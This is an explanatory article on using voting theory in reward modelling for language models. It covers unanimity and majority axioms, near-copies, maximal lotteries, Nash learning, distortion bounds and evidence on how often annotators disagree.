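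Penalising the reward model only when it disagrees with a majority restores pairwise majority consistency but not unanimity. There is a proof that no rule in this setting can guarantee unanimity if it uses only which side has the majority in each pair. Such a rule treats a 51 percent majority and a 100 percent majority alike, so when no set of weights can satisfy every majority, it may violate the unanimous one.

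Their replacement is called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It builds a ranking from the top down:

1. Wherever all voters agree on a pair, fix the order of that pair.
2. Find the responses that some set of weights could put first without violating the fixed orders, and choose the one with the most majority wins.
3. Repeat this for second place, third place and so on, keeping the places already filled.

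A computer can check each step efficiently with linear programming. The rule satisfies unanimity, pairwise majority consistency and majority consistency. It also satisfies winner monotonicity, which means moving the winner up in someone's ranking never makes it lose.

Applying the rule requires knowing the majority's preference on every pair and whether that preference is unanimous. Developers usually have a few comparisons from each annotator, so they would have to estimate both from samples or predict each person's full ranking. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they were not trying to outperform existing methods.

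It is also unclear whether developers should want pairwise majority consistency. Hollender and Kraiczy consider a population split between two sets of weights. If 51 percent have the first set, the axiom can require the reward model to adopt that set. If two in every hundred people then move to the second set, the model must switch too. In many applications, a developer might reasonably prefer weights in between.

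This work suggests that AI developers can't always use existing voting rules unchanged. The Kemeny rule, for example, chooses the ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters. It satisfies unanimity in an ordinary election, but Ge and colleagues found that it no longer does when the ranking has to come from a linear reward model. Theorists could apply the axioms to reward learning fairly easily, but they had to redesign the rules.

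### Would bigger models or better data help?

Modern reward models are much more flexible than a list of weights, but Hollender and Kraiczy show that this flexibility alone does not guarantee unanimity. Unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network with one hidden layer and a limit on the size of its parameters. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

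For reward models that are polynomials of degree $d$, their counterexamples use $d(d+1)+2$ candidate responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. A developer would rarely compare 112 responses to one prompt, but a reward model uses the same parameters for tens of thousands of prompts, so even a large model can't fit every comparison separately.

Richer models also run into majority cycles. Dong and colleagues point out that a reward model must give two responses the same score if its internal representation can't distinguish them. A more detailed representation removes that source of error, but it can also expose cycles that the cruder one had hidden, which no set of scores can reproduce. In their tests with two pretrained text encoders on joke ratings, sushi rankings and comparisons of chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size.

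Better data might help more. The conference abstract of *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* claimed that comparisons spread uniformly across the space of features would "exactly recover the axiomatic guarantees". In a later revision, Hollender and Kraiczy narrow that claim. Each comparison can be pictured as an arrow from one response to the other in the space of features. For linear rewards, and voters who don't all have the same priorities, unanimity holds if the arrows are spread evenly over all directions and have the same length. If their lengths differ, unanimity can fail even when the directions are evenly spread. Pairwise majority consistency can fail even when both conditions are met.

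A developer can easily make the lengths equal by rescaling every difference before fitting the model. In the six-response example, this alone puts C′ back above C, because the comparison between them now counts as much as any other. Covering all directions evenly is harder, because a developer might have to reweight the existing comparisons or pay for new ones, and real representations have far more than two features. Hollender and Kraiczy have not worked out how many comparisons this would take.

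### Near-copies change the result

The Borda count has another weakness that matters for language models. Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, so A wins. Now add B′, a slightly worse version of B that everyone ranks immediately below it. The larger group ranks the answers A, B, B′ and the smaller group ranks them B, B′, A. The average Borda scores are:

| Answer | Calculation | Score |
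|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 × 2 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 | 1.4 |
| B′ | 0.4 × 1 | 0.4 |

B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. In a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these preferences, A goes from 0.41 points ahead of B to about 0.31 points behind. The fitted scores now imply that about 58 percent of annotators prefer B to A, when only 40 percent do. This violates independence of clones, the axiom that adding a near-copy of one alternative should not change which other alternative wins.

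Copies can change the result even when annotators don't all agree that one version is worse, as they do with B′, but choose between paraphrases almost at random, as they might in practice. Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank A first, so A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and suppose B beats C by 75 to 25. A comes first, with an average of 1.2 wins to B's 1.15. Then add C′, a paraphrase that annotators can't tell apart from C. A rises to 1.8, but B rises to 1.9 and overtakes it, because B beats C and C′ by a wider margin than A does.

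Near-copies are much more common in this setting than in elections because a language model generates the candidates, and Halpern and colleagues note that it tends to produce the same few answers in many wordings. Developers can delete exact duplicates, but paraphrases are harder to find. The number of versions of an answer in the dataset therefore depends partly on how the developer sampled and filtered responses, which has nothing to do with what annotators want.

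*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) adapts the independence of clones axiom to reward models. It defines a training method as robust to approximate clones if adding a response very close to an existing one barely changes any of the scores, and if the two similar responses get nearly the same score. This is stricter than the original axiom, which protects only the winner. The paper shows that standard Bradley–Terry training is not robust, even if annotators feel similarly about similar responses and every pair is compared often enough to reveal the true preference rates.

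Their solution is to give crowded responses less weight. They treat every possible response as a point in a space, and assign each point to the nearest response in the dataset. A response's weight is the share of the space that belongs to it. If $w(y)$ is that weight, the training minimises

$$-\sum_{y,z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2,$$

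where the last term keeps the scores from growing too large. In one example, the space is a square with responses at three of its corners, and the response at the top right has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-copy beside it leaves the original with 0.025 and gives the copy about 0.395. Together they have about 0.42, only slightly more than the original had alone, and the weights of the other two responses barely change. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones.

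The guarantee depends on how the developer measures similarity. Two medical answers might share nearly every word but recommend different doses, and a measure that treats them as copies would split one answer's weight between them. The weighting also favours isolated responses. Gibberish far from everything else could get a large share of the space, so comparisons against it would count heavily. Halpern and colleagues say that developers no longer have to detect duplicates but must instead specify when responses count as close. That still requires judgment, but developers can state their choice openly so that others can check it.

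### Evidence from trained models

Procaccia and colleagues come closest to showing one of these failures in practice. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write descriptions of Paris and to play three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. They then trained small neural networks as reward models on the resulting comparisons. With the original data, romance-focused descriptions got the highest average score. After the researchers added near-copies to the dataset, art-focused descriptions scored highest. With the weighted method, adding the near-copies left the average scores roughly the same.

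The experiment shows that near-copies can change which answers a neural reward model scores highest, and that the problem doesn't depend on the exact assumptions of the theorem. But it used one prompt and simulated annotators, and the researchers did not train a language model on the scores. They say the experiment doesn't show how common clones are, and that ordinary answers to this prompt might not fall so neatly into three groups.

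Using data for real chatbots, Siththaranjan and colleagues estimated a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. When they applied this method to RLHF, it detected hidden context in the data and made the model significantly less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. This suggests that merging conflicting judgments into one score can do practical harm, but it doesn't show whether the Borda count caused the harm or whether any rule that produces a single score would have done the same.

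None of these papers shows a trained chatbot that gives worse answers because its reward model reversed a unanimous preference or counted near-copies as separate candidates. A developer could test the effect of near-copies fairly easily by adding paraphrases of some responses to an existing dataset, retraining the reward model, and seeing whether the language model's answers change. Reversals of unanimous preferences would be harder to find in data with only one label per comparison.

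## What training methods does voting theory offer instead?

A developer who wants to see where people disagree can collect several judgments of each prompt and combine them with a rule chosen in advance. Conitzer and colleagues call this reinforcement learning from collective human feedback, or RLCHF. They sketched two versions, along with a third scheme that replaces the reward with a simulated vote, but tested none of them. Other researchers have changed the goal of training, the loss function or the number of reward models, and some have run experiments.

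### Adding an explicit vote

In the version closest to an election, a jury ranks the responses to each prompt. The developer merges the rankings with a rule such as ranked pairs and trains the reward model on the result. The later training steps stay the same.

A jury of five costs five times as much per prompt as one annotator, and it is still a rough guide to what people in general want. If 60 percent of annotators prefer A to B, the majority of a randomly chosen five-person jury will choose A 68 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a single annotator and 85 percent for a 25-person jury. The merged ranking also doesn't record how close the vote was, so the reward model learns the same thing from a 13–12 split as from a unanimous jury. The reward model still has to fit all the merged rankings with one set of parameters. Hollender and Kraiczy showed that this can reverse a preference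 even when there is only one annotator, and a merged ranking is in effect one annotator.

The other version of RLCHF keeps individuals apart for longer. The developer trains a model $\psi$ to predict how a person with features $f_i$ would rate response $y$ to prompt $x$. The developer then draws up $N$ profiles that represent the people the system will affect, predicts a rating for each, and combines the ratings with a welfare function $W$:

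$$r(x,y) = W\big(\psi(x,f_1,y),\dots,\psi(x,f_N,y)\big).$$

Each annotator needs to judge only a few responses, because the model predicts the rest. If the annotators are mostly young, the developer can compensate by including more profiles of older people. Conitzer and colleagues also suggest letting annotators explain their views in their own words and having a language model turn the explanations into ratings.

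The choice of $W$ is a value judgment. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both have an average utility of 2, but Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities together, favours the first, by 4 to 3 if there are two people.

A developer who collects one comparison per annotator can't apply that measure, because two responses will each win half the time whether everyone is indifferent or half the population strongly prefers each one. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator are enough to tell such populations apart, under mild conditions on how preferences relate to the features of the responses.

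The main weakness is that most of the votes are predictions by $\psi$, not ratings people gave. If two people have the same recorded features but opposite views, the model predicts the same rating for both, so the welfare function can't take their disagreement into account. Adding more features would help, but annotators would have to reveal more about themselves.

A simulated vote uses the same predicted ratings to choose a winning response, and the developer trains the language model to imitate the winners. The voting rule could also choose a list of three responses. More radically, the vote could take place each time a user asks a question. The language model would write several candidate answers, the simulated people would vote, and the user would see the winner.

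With 20 candidates and 500 simulated people, that takes 10,000 predicted ratings per question, but the developer could change the voting rule without retraining anything. The result would also depend less on how often the starting model gives each answer. In the earlier example, a model that began by giving the unanimously preferred answer 10 percent of the time still gave it only 23 percent of the time after training. If we draw 20 candidates from the starting model, that answer appears at least once about 88 percent of the time, and any rule that satisfies unanimity would then choose it over the other one. But the vote can only choose among the candidates, and Conitzer and colleagues imagine drawing them from a model with no fine-tuning, which may produce 20 poor ones.

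### A lottery for majority cycles

When majorities form a cycle, any rule that picks a single winner has to overrule one of them. A maximal lottery picks an alternative at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other lottery beats it in expected majority support. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in the 1960s, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984.

The 23 voters in the earlier example produced a cycle in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. We can put the margins in a matrix, where each entry shows how many more voters prefer the row to the column:

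| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | −7 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 7 | −3 | 0 |

Now treat the matrix as a game. Two players each name a response without seeing the other's choice, and the row player wins the number of points shown. It resembles rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes. A player who always names the same response will lose to an opponent who notices, so the best strategy is to randomise. The right probabilities make the expected margin against every response zero:

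$$-p_B + 7p_C = 0, \qquad p_A - 3p_C = 0, \qquad -7p_A + 3p_B = 0.$$

The solution is $p_A = 3/11$, $p_B = 7/11$ and $p_C = 1/11$. A model that followed this lottery would answer A 27 percent of the time, B 64 percent and C 9 percent. B gets the highest probability because the only response that beats it, A, loses heavily to C. The Borda count instead ranks C first.

If 51 percent of people prefer one response and 49 percent prefer another, the maximal lottery always gives the majority's response, so it isn't a form of proportional representation. It randomizes between responses only when there is no Condorcet winner or when there is an exact tie. Among the 23 voters, the single switch that makes B the Condorcet winner would raise B's probability from 64 to 100 percent.

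Maximal lotteries handle exact copies well, but Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can still change them. For example, if everyone slightly prefers a reworded version of the winning answer, that version takes all of the original's probability. That seems fairly harmless, since users get the same advice in different words.

### Training a model to play the game

A language model already chooses its answers at random from a distribution, so a developer can try to train it towards the maximal lottery. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed a way to do this. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which looks at two responses together and estimates the chance that a person prefers one to the other. Unlike a set of scores, these estimates can form a cycle. Training then looks for the language model $\pi$ that does best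 against its toughest opponent $\pi'$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

In practice, the language model competes against versions of itself. It writes one response, its opponent writes another, and the preference model's estimate serves as the reward. In the algorithm Munos and colleagues call Nash-MD, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the starting model. Because the opponent changes along with the model, the model can't keep earning high rewards with an answer that some other answer beats.

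*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that the solution to this game is the maximal lottery from voting theory when there is a single prompt, a finite set of responses and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. The result still holds when people are indifferent between some responses, as long as they choose between those at random.

The same paper tests the idea on a real language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, but on an artificial task in which the prompt asks for a favourite colour out of red, green and blue. The researchers simulated a population, drew 2,048 comparisons from it, and trained one copy of the model with standard RLHF and another with a self-play method. For the five people described earlier, three of whom put blue first, the RLHF model answered red almost every time and the self-play model answered blue. When the researchers removed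 green, both models answered blue. They also simulated three people whose preferences form a balanced cycle. The self-play model gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on green, which had no more support than the others.

Theory already predicts all of these results. The experiment shows that ordinary neural network training can reach the predicted answers, at least when there are only three, each one word long.

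These solutions are harder to reach when the responses are long and the population is real. Munos and colleagues proved that Nash-MD converges to the solution when the model can store a separate probability for each response, which no large language model does. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analysed a simple form of self-play under more realistic assumptions and found that it may be unstable. The paper adds a stabilising step and proves that the final model then converges, not just the average of the models along the way. It also describes a more practical version of this method, Nash Prox. Both papers also applied their methods to language models, and Munos and colleagues used theirs for summarising text.

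### How much satisfaction can a voting rule lose?

A developer may care less about winning majorities than about how satisfied people are on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much average satisfaction a method can lose because it sees only comparisons. They assume that person $i$ gets a utility $u_i(y)$ between 0 and 1 from response $y$, and prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability

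$$\sigma\big(\eta\,(u_i(y)-u_i(z))\big).$$

The parameter $\eta$ describes how closely people's choices follow their preferences. If someone values one response at 1 and another at 0, they pick the better one 73 percent of the time when $\eta = 1$ and 99.3 percent of the time when $\eta = 5$. Each method is then measured by its distortion, the worst-case ratio that Dai and Fleisig recommended, applied here to average utility. A distortion of 3 means that in the worst case people could have been three times as satisfied.

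Distortion grows as people choose more sharply, because the noise in their choices carries information about how strongly they feel. Suppose that, of the five people choosing colours, the three who put blue first value it at 1, red at 0.9 and green at 0. The other two value red at 1, green at 0.5 and blue at 0. Red's average utility is 0.94 and blue's is only 0.6. With $\eta = 10$, the three choose blue over red only 73 percent of the time because they barely care. Red wins 56 percent of its comparisons with blue, and the maximal lottery correctly gives red. With $\eta = 100$, the three choose blue almost every time, as if they cared a great deal. Blue then wins 60 percent of the comparisons, and the lottery switches to blue.

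This also shows that the maximal lottery isn't always the better rule. With $\eta = 100$, the Borda count would still choose red. The lottery's advantage is its worst-case guarantee.

The proof of that guarantee is short. Let $U(\pi)$ be the average utility that a model $\pi$ delivers. If $\pi$ is the maximal lottery, it wins at least half of its comparisons against any other model, including the best possible model $\pi^*$. The curve $\sigma$ is not a straight line, but we can bound it with two straight lines over the range of possible utilities, which gives

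$$0 \le P(\pi \succ \pi^*) - \tfrac12 \le \eta\,\big(L\,U(\pi) - \ell\,U(\pi^*)\big).$$

Here $L = 1/4$ is the slope of $\sigma$ at zero and $\ell = (\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12)/\eta$ is its average slope between 0 and $\eta$. Rearranging, we get

$$\frac{U(\pi^*)}{U(\pi)} \le \frac{L}{\ell} = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}.$$

The bound is about 2.5 when $\eta = 5$ and about 5 when $\eta = 10$. The argument for the Borda count uses the straight lines twice, so its bound is the square of the first bound, or about 6.4 when $\eta = 5$ and 25 when $\eta = 10$. The Borda count's true distortion is between about $\eta$ and $\eta^2/4$ when $\eta$ is large.

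If each person supplies one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion lower than the lottery's, which is about $\eta/2$. Suppose $\eta = 10$ and there are 100 possible responses. One of them, the gem, is worth 1 to 31.6 percent of people and nothing to everyone else. The other 99 are each worth 0.1 to the remaining 68.4 percent and nothing to the gem's supporters. The gem wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because its supporters nearly always choose it and everyone else chooses it 27 percent of the time. Comparisons between any two of the other responses also split evenly. The data therefore don't show which response is the gem, although its average utility is 0.32 and the others' is 0.07.

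If each person answered several comparisons, a rule could look for individuals who keep choosing the same response. Gölz and colleagues show that this can't help any rule that gives little weight to a Condorcet loser, an alternative that loses a majority vote against every other one. The Borda count and maximal lotteries are both such rules. To benefit from the extra comparisons, a developer would have to accept a rule that sometimes favours a response because a minority strongly prefers it, even though it loses every majority vote.

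Standard RLHF can do far worse when developers limit how far the model may drift from its starting point, as they usually do. With $\eta$ still at 10, suppose that two people in 10,000 value response B at 1 and both A and C at 0, while everyone else values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. If annotators almost never compare A and B directly, their rewards depend on how often each beats C. B beats C slightly more often than A does, because of its few supporters, so it gets the higher reward. This does no harm if the model can learn to answer C. But if the starting model almost never produces C and can't move far, training pushes it towards B instead of A, and average utility ends up about 500 times lower than it would have been with A.

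Gölz and colleagues prove that this kind of loss can grow exponentially with $\eta$. Direct Preference Optimization has the same problem, while Nash learning keeps its bound of about $\eta/2$ at any permitted distance from the starting model. The example works only if annotators mostly compare responses that the model hardly ever gives. A developer who samples the comparisons from the starting model avoids this mismatch, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF could do in that case.

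All these theorems assume that we can add utilities across people, the assumption that also made Dai and Fleisig's version of the Condorcet criterion questionable. The theorems describe worst cases, and a typical population may lose much less.

### Changing the loss function

Nash learning needs a new kind of training, but a developer can get closer to some voting rules by replacing only the formula that scores the reward model's mistakes. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, propose two such formulas. One imitates the Kemeny rule, which minimises disagreements with the voters. If $\Delta$ is the amount by which the preferred response outscores the rejected one, the loss for that comparison is

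$$\sigma(-\Delta/\tau).$$

When $\tau$ is small, this is close to 0 if the scores agree with the annotator and close to 1 if they don't, so the total loss counts disagreements. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps growing as a mistake gets larger, so it also depends on the size of the score gaps.

In the colour example, 40 percent of people disagree with the ranking blue, red, green about blue and red, and 40 percent disagree with it about blue and green, for an average of 0.8 disagreements per person. The ranking red, green, blue averages 1.2, and no ranking averages less than 0.8. The new loss puts blue first, while Bradley–Terry puts red first.

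The same flat shape makes training harder. With $\tau = 1$, if the reward model scores the wrong response 10 points higher, the slope of this loss is about 0.00005, compared with about 1 for the Bradley–Terry loss, so training barely corrects the mistake. An and colleagues also list unanimity among the method's properties, but the Kemeny rule itself can't guarantee unanimity in a linear reward model.

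Their other formula is meant to follow the Copeland rule, which counts majority wins, but the case for it is weaker. In the theorem linking it to Copeland, wins are counted using the learned scores rather than the voters' preferences. Scores always form a consistent ranking, so the theorem doesn't show that training finds the response with the most majority wins. Without the term that keeps scores small, the sharpest form of this loss is −1 for each agreement and +1 for each disagreement. Minimising it is the same as minimising disagreements, which is what the Kemeny rule does.

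An and colleagues tested both formulas on simulated preferences over five, seven or nine alternatives. They gave each alternative its own score and used no language model. The Kemeny-style loss came much closer to the Kemeny ranking than Bradley–Terry did. The Copeland-style loss found the Copeland winner when there was a stable majority but was unreliable near ties. Good results on simulated elections may not carry over to new ones. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) describe research in which neural networks learned to predict a voting rule's winners accurately but often violated the rule's axioms on unfamiliar ballots.

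### Keeping several reward models

Each of these methods still produces one standard for everybody, even if that standard is sometimes a lottery. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes keeping a set of weighted reward models. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward models that prefer one response matches the share of annotators who prefer it.

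The colour example needs two reward models. One ranks red over green over blue and has a 40 percent weight, and the other ranks blue over red over green and has a 60 percent weight. The developer can train a language model on each and pick one at random for each user according to these weights, which produces blue 60 percent of the time and red 40 percent. Halpern and colleagues mention other uses for the models, such as showing several answers side by side or letting users pick the model that suits them.

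The method doesn't require information about who gave which label or which groups exist. The 2025 paper proves that the number of reward models required grows no faster than $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average calibration error the developer will accept. It also proves that leaving out extreme viewpoints worsens calibration only slightly, and that a limited number of comparisons is enough to learn a set of models that works on new comparisons. The drawback is that the developer must train and run several models instead of one.

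A set of viewpoints can match every pairwise split even if nobody holds them. Suppose half the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every comparison splits evenly, as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B. A developer who saw only the splits could infer the second pair of rankings, and the system would then give B half the time, though it is nobody's first choice. Asking each annotator for two or more related comparisons would help rule this out.

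### Do the new rules make better models?

None of this shows that a chatbot trained with a better voting rule serves people better. The RLCHF schemes were proposals, the distortion results are theorems, and the loss functions in *Differential Voting* have only been tested in simulations. Researchers have gone furthest with Nash learning, which they have used on ordinary language tasks. But they usually compare two language models by asking which one's answers people prefer, and Nash learning trains directly for that. Even if all the annotators agreed, a model trained this way could win because judging two responses together is more accurate than scoring them separately.

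The objection also works only if we know what "better" means. In the colour example, standard RLHF gives red, the best compromise; the maximal lottery gives blue, which has majority support; and the calibrated set gives a mixture, in which each group gets its share. No benchmark can determine which of these a developer should want, but once the developer has decided, an experiment can show whether a method produces it.

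Such an experiment would need several people to judge each prompt, and the researchers would need to track each person across prompts. They would train the same starting model under different rules, then ask people who supplied none of the training data to rate the results. They would report both the average rating and how the least satisfied people fared, since two rules with the same average could treat a minority very differently. The Kemeny-style loss would be an easy place to start, because a developer can try it on existing data by changing a few lines of code.

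## How often would a different rule change the result?

A developer has little reason to pay for such an experiment if the rules nearly always agree. The Borda count, instant runoff and the Copeland rule can give three different results on an example constructed to make them disagree, but real feedback may rarely resemble that example.

### When rules agree and when they split

With only two responses, all of these rules choose the one that the majority prefers. They can disagree only when there are three or more:

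| Situation | Rankings | Most first choices | Instant runoff | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-consensus | 90 rank A, B, C; 10 rank B, C, A | A | A | A | A |
| Close contest | 51 rank A, B, C; 49 rank B, C, A | A | A | B | A |
| Polarised groups | 40 rank A, C, B; 35 rank B, C, A; 25 rank C, B, A | A | B | C | C |
| Majority cycle | 2 rank A, B, C; 2 rank B, C, A; 1 ranks C, A, B | A and B tie | A | B | All three tie |

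In the close contest, only Borda picks a response other than the majority's first choice, as it did in the colour example. With $m$ responses, Borda is guaranteed to pick the majority's first choice only when more than $(m-1)/m$ of the annotators rank it first. That threshold is two-thirds with three responses and 90 percent with ten.

The polarised case has no cycle, yet three different responses can win, depending on the voting rule. C beats A by 60 to 40 and B by 65 to 35, but instant runoff eliminates it first because it has the fewest first choices.

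### How often do annotators disagree?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels behind two datasets that had previously been available only with the labels combined. Four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses in MultiPref, and three to five judged each of about 12,000 in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as divergent if the annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. In 11 percent of MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least two annotators significantly preferred opposite responses.

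These rates may be high partly because annotators make careless mistakes. If four annotators all want the same thing but each clicks the wrong button 10 percent of the time, at least one will disagree with the others on 34 percent of pairs.

To find out what was behind the disagreements, three of the researchers read 50 divergent pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair:

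| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The table supports that, but it doesn't show that most disagreements are about moral values. A length setting in the chatbot could satisfy both someone who likes short answers and someone who likes long ones. Two people who read an ambiguous prompt differently might agree completely once the user clarified it. Safety is the clearest conflict of values in the table, and it appears in only one of the datasets.

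The sample is also small, since 14 percent of 50 pairs is only seven, and the researchers inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of labels for hateful and offensive posts, likewise acknowledges that when three annotators split two to one, the one who disagreed may have misread the post. Having the same people judge some pairs twice would help, because a careless choice is less likely to recur than a settled preference.

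A genuine disagreement needn't change the winner. Zhang and colleagues trained one set of Bradley–Terry reward models on majority labels and another on every annotator's label. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the majority-label models gave the response they favoured a 79 percent chance of winning on average, and the all-label models gave theirs 67 percent. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 75 and 72 percent. Both kinds were about as confident when annotators had split as when they had agreed. The choice of labels therefore affected the models' confidence, but these averages don't show how often the two kinds favoured different responses.

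### Are majority cycles common?

Cycles are rare in political elections. *BallotRank* (2026) found a Condorcet winner in 99.6 percent of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States and 98.7 percent of 1,070 Scottish council elections. Only 73.6 percent of 22,309 polls on a free voting website had one, but some of the rest may have had ties instead of cycles, especially if few people voted.

There seems to be no comparable count for judgments of chatbot answers. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests reward models on a dataset of cyclic preferences, but it creates the cycles by changing the criterion between comparisons. For instance, response A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. The dataset is useful for testing whether a model can represent cycles, but it isn't evidence that majorities of annotators form them.

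Theory predicts that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, studied annotators who each draw a ranking at random. In the simplest version, every ranking is equally likely. Three annotators can then rank three responses in $6^3 = 216$ ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle, a chance of 1 in 18. But 99 responses contain 33 separate groups of three, and the chance that none of those groups has a cycle is

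$$\left(\tfrac{17}{18}\right)^{33} \approx 0.15.$$

The chance of a cycle somewhere is therefore at least 85 percent. Liu and colleagues prove that this chance approaches 100 percent exponentially fast, even when some rankings are more likely than others, within fixed limits.

A cycle among the worst responses doesn't affect which one comes first, so the chance of having a Condorcet winner matters more than the chance of a cycle. Liu and colleagues show that with three annotators, this chance shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of responses, so quadrupling the responses roughly halves it. With many annotators, it shrinks almost in proportion to $1/n$.

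These results depend heavily on the assumption that rankings are random. If most annotators agree on the best response, it remains the Condorcet winner however many bad answers we add. Political candidates often line up from left to right, which makes cycles less likely, while chatbot answers can differ in length, tone and caution at once. Cycles could therefore be much more common among chatbot answers than in elections, but still much rarer than the random model predicts.

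### Trying several rules on the same feedback

In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), Rachel Freedman, who co-wrote the 2024 position paper, ran four rules on the same rankings. She simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries by giving them different weights on moral concerns such as care, equality and authority. Juries of 30 ranked candidate answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. She drew each type of jury 200 times and recorded which answer won most often under first-choice voting, Borda, instant runoff and Copeland.

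When Freedman drew all the jurors from the same century, the four rules had the same most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. When she mixed the centuries, they did so in only one of three. Freedman suggests that the choice of rule may matter more for diverse juries, but her results only partly support this. The 20th-century jurors' rankings had an average correlation of only 0.08 or 0.09, yet the four rules had the same most frequent winner on all three questions. Both single-century cases with different winners came from the 21st-century juries, whose rankings were much more alike. Jurors can disagree a lot and still leave one answer ahead under every rule. Freedman also chose the jurors' moral weights by hand, and three questions are too few to estimate how often the choice of rule changes the result.

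In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) used the choices of 2,387 annotators from Community Alignment, a public dataset of preferences between chatbot answers. They summarised each person's choices as weights on 15 features of the text, then calculated how well each annotator would fare if the system maximised total utility, followed standard RLHF, or copied an annotator picked at random. Under all three methods, some annotators would be worse off than if the system chose between responses by coin toss.

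A fourth method maximised total utility without letting anyone fall below a chosen floor. It protected the people who did worst, but average utility fell as the researchers raised the floor. Most of that drop came from accommodating a few annotators whose preferences, when met, greatly reduced everyone else's utility.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their model, standard RLHF gives everyone the same expected utility as copying a random annotator if people always choose the response they prefer and the mix of annotators is the same for every comparison. A developer who switched between these methods would therefore change very little. Adding a floor does change who gains and who loses, but the calculation uses fitted preferences rather than people's actual votes and doesn't count how many winning responses would change.

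Outside AI training, *Deliberative Curation* (2026) compares simple majority voting with the decisions of Community Notes, a program in which users of the social network X rate notes that add context to posts. Community Notes looks for agreement between people who usually disagree, so it could easily reach different verdicts from a majority vote. The two methods agreed on 99.1 percent of the 1,670 notes in the sample, which had about 202,000 ratings. But the sample excluded notes that the program hadn't classified as either helpful or unhelpful, and the two methods are most likely to differ on those.

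### Which compromise do people prefer?

A majority vote can override a few people who care a great deal. OpenAI described an example from a project it funded to gather public input on AI. Each session included a small group who felt strongly that it was wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions, and majority voting led to outcomes they strongly disagreed with. If a rule counts how much people care, its designers also have to decide whether to add people's utilities or multiply them.

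Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people in the United States to choose between health policies that would affect three equally large groups. In one scenario, the policies reduced the cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
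| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The utilitarian sum is highest for the second policy, which saves the most money overall. The Nash product is highest for the third, because a very low number for any group lowers the whole product.

When the two methods disagreed, participants strongly favoured the Nash product. Those who saw only the numbers chose its answer 54 percent of the time and the utilitarian answer 17 percent of the time. Charts raised support for the Nash product to between 67 and 76 percent, even when the chart was designed to illustrate the utilitarian sum. The results without charts are less reliable, because when both methods recommended the same policy, participants without charts chose it only 42 percent of the time, not much better than the 33 percent expected from guessing.

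GPT-4 favoured the Nash product even more strongly than people did. But in the main set of scenarios, when the two methods agreed, GPT-4 reliably chose their shared answer only if the prompt described how to calculate the product. Something other than the Nash product may therefore explain its choices, and a developer shouldn't assume that it would compromise as people do.

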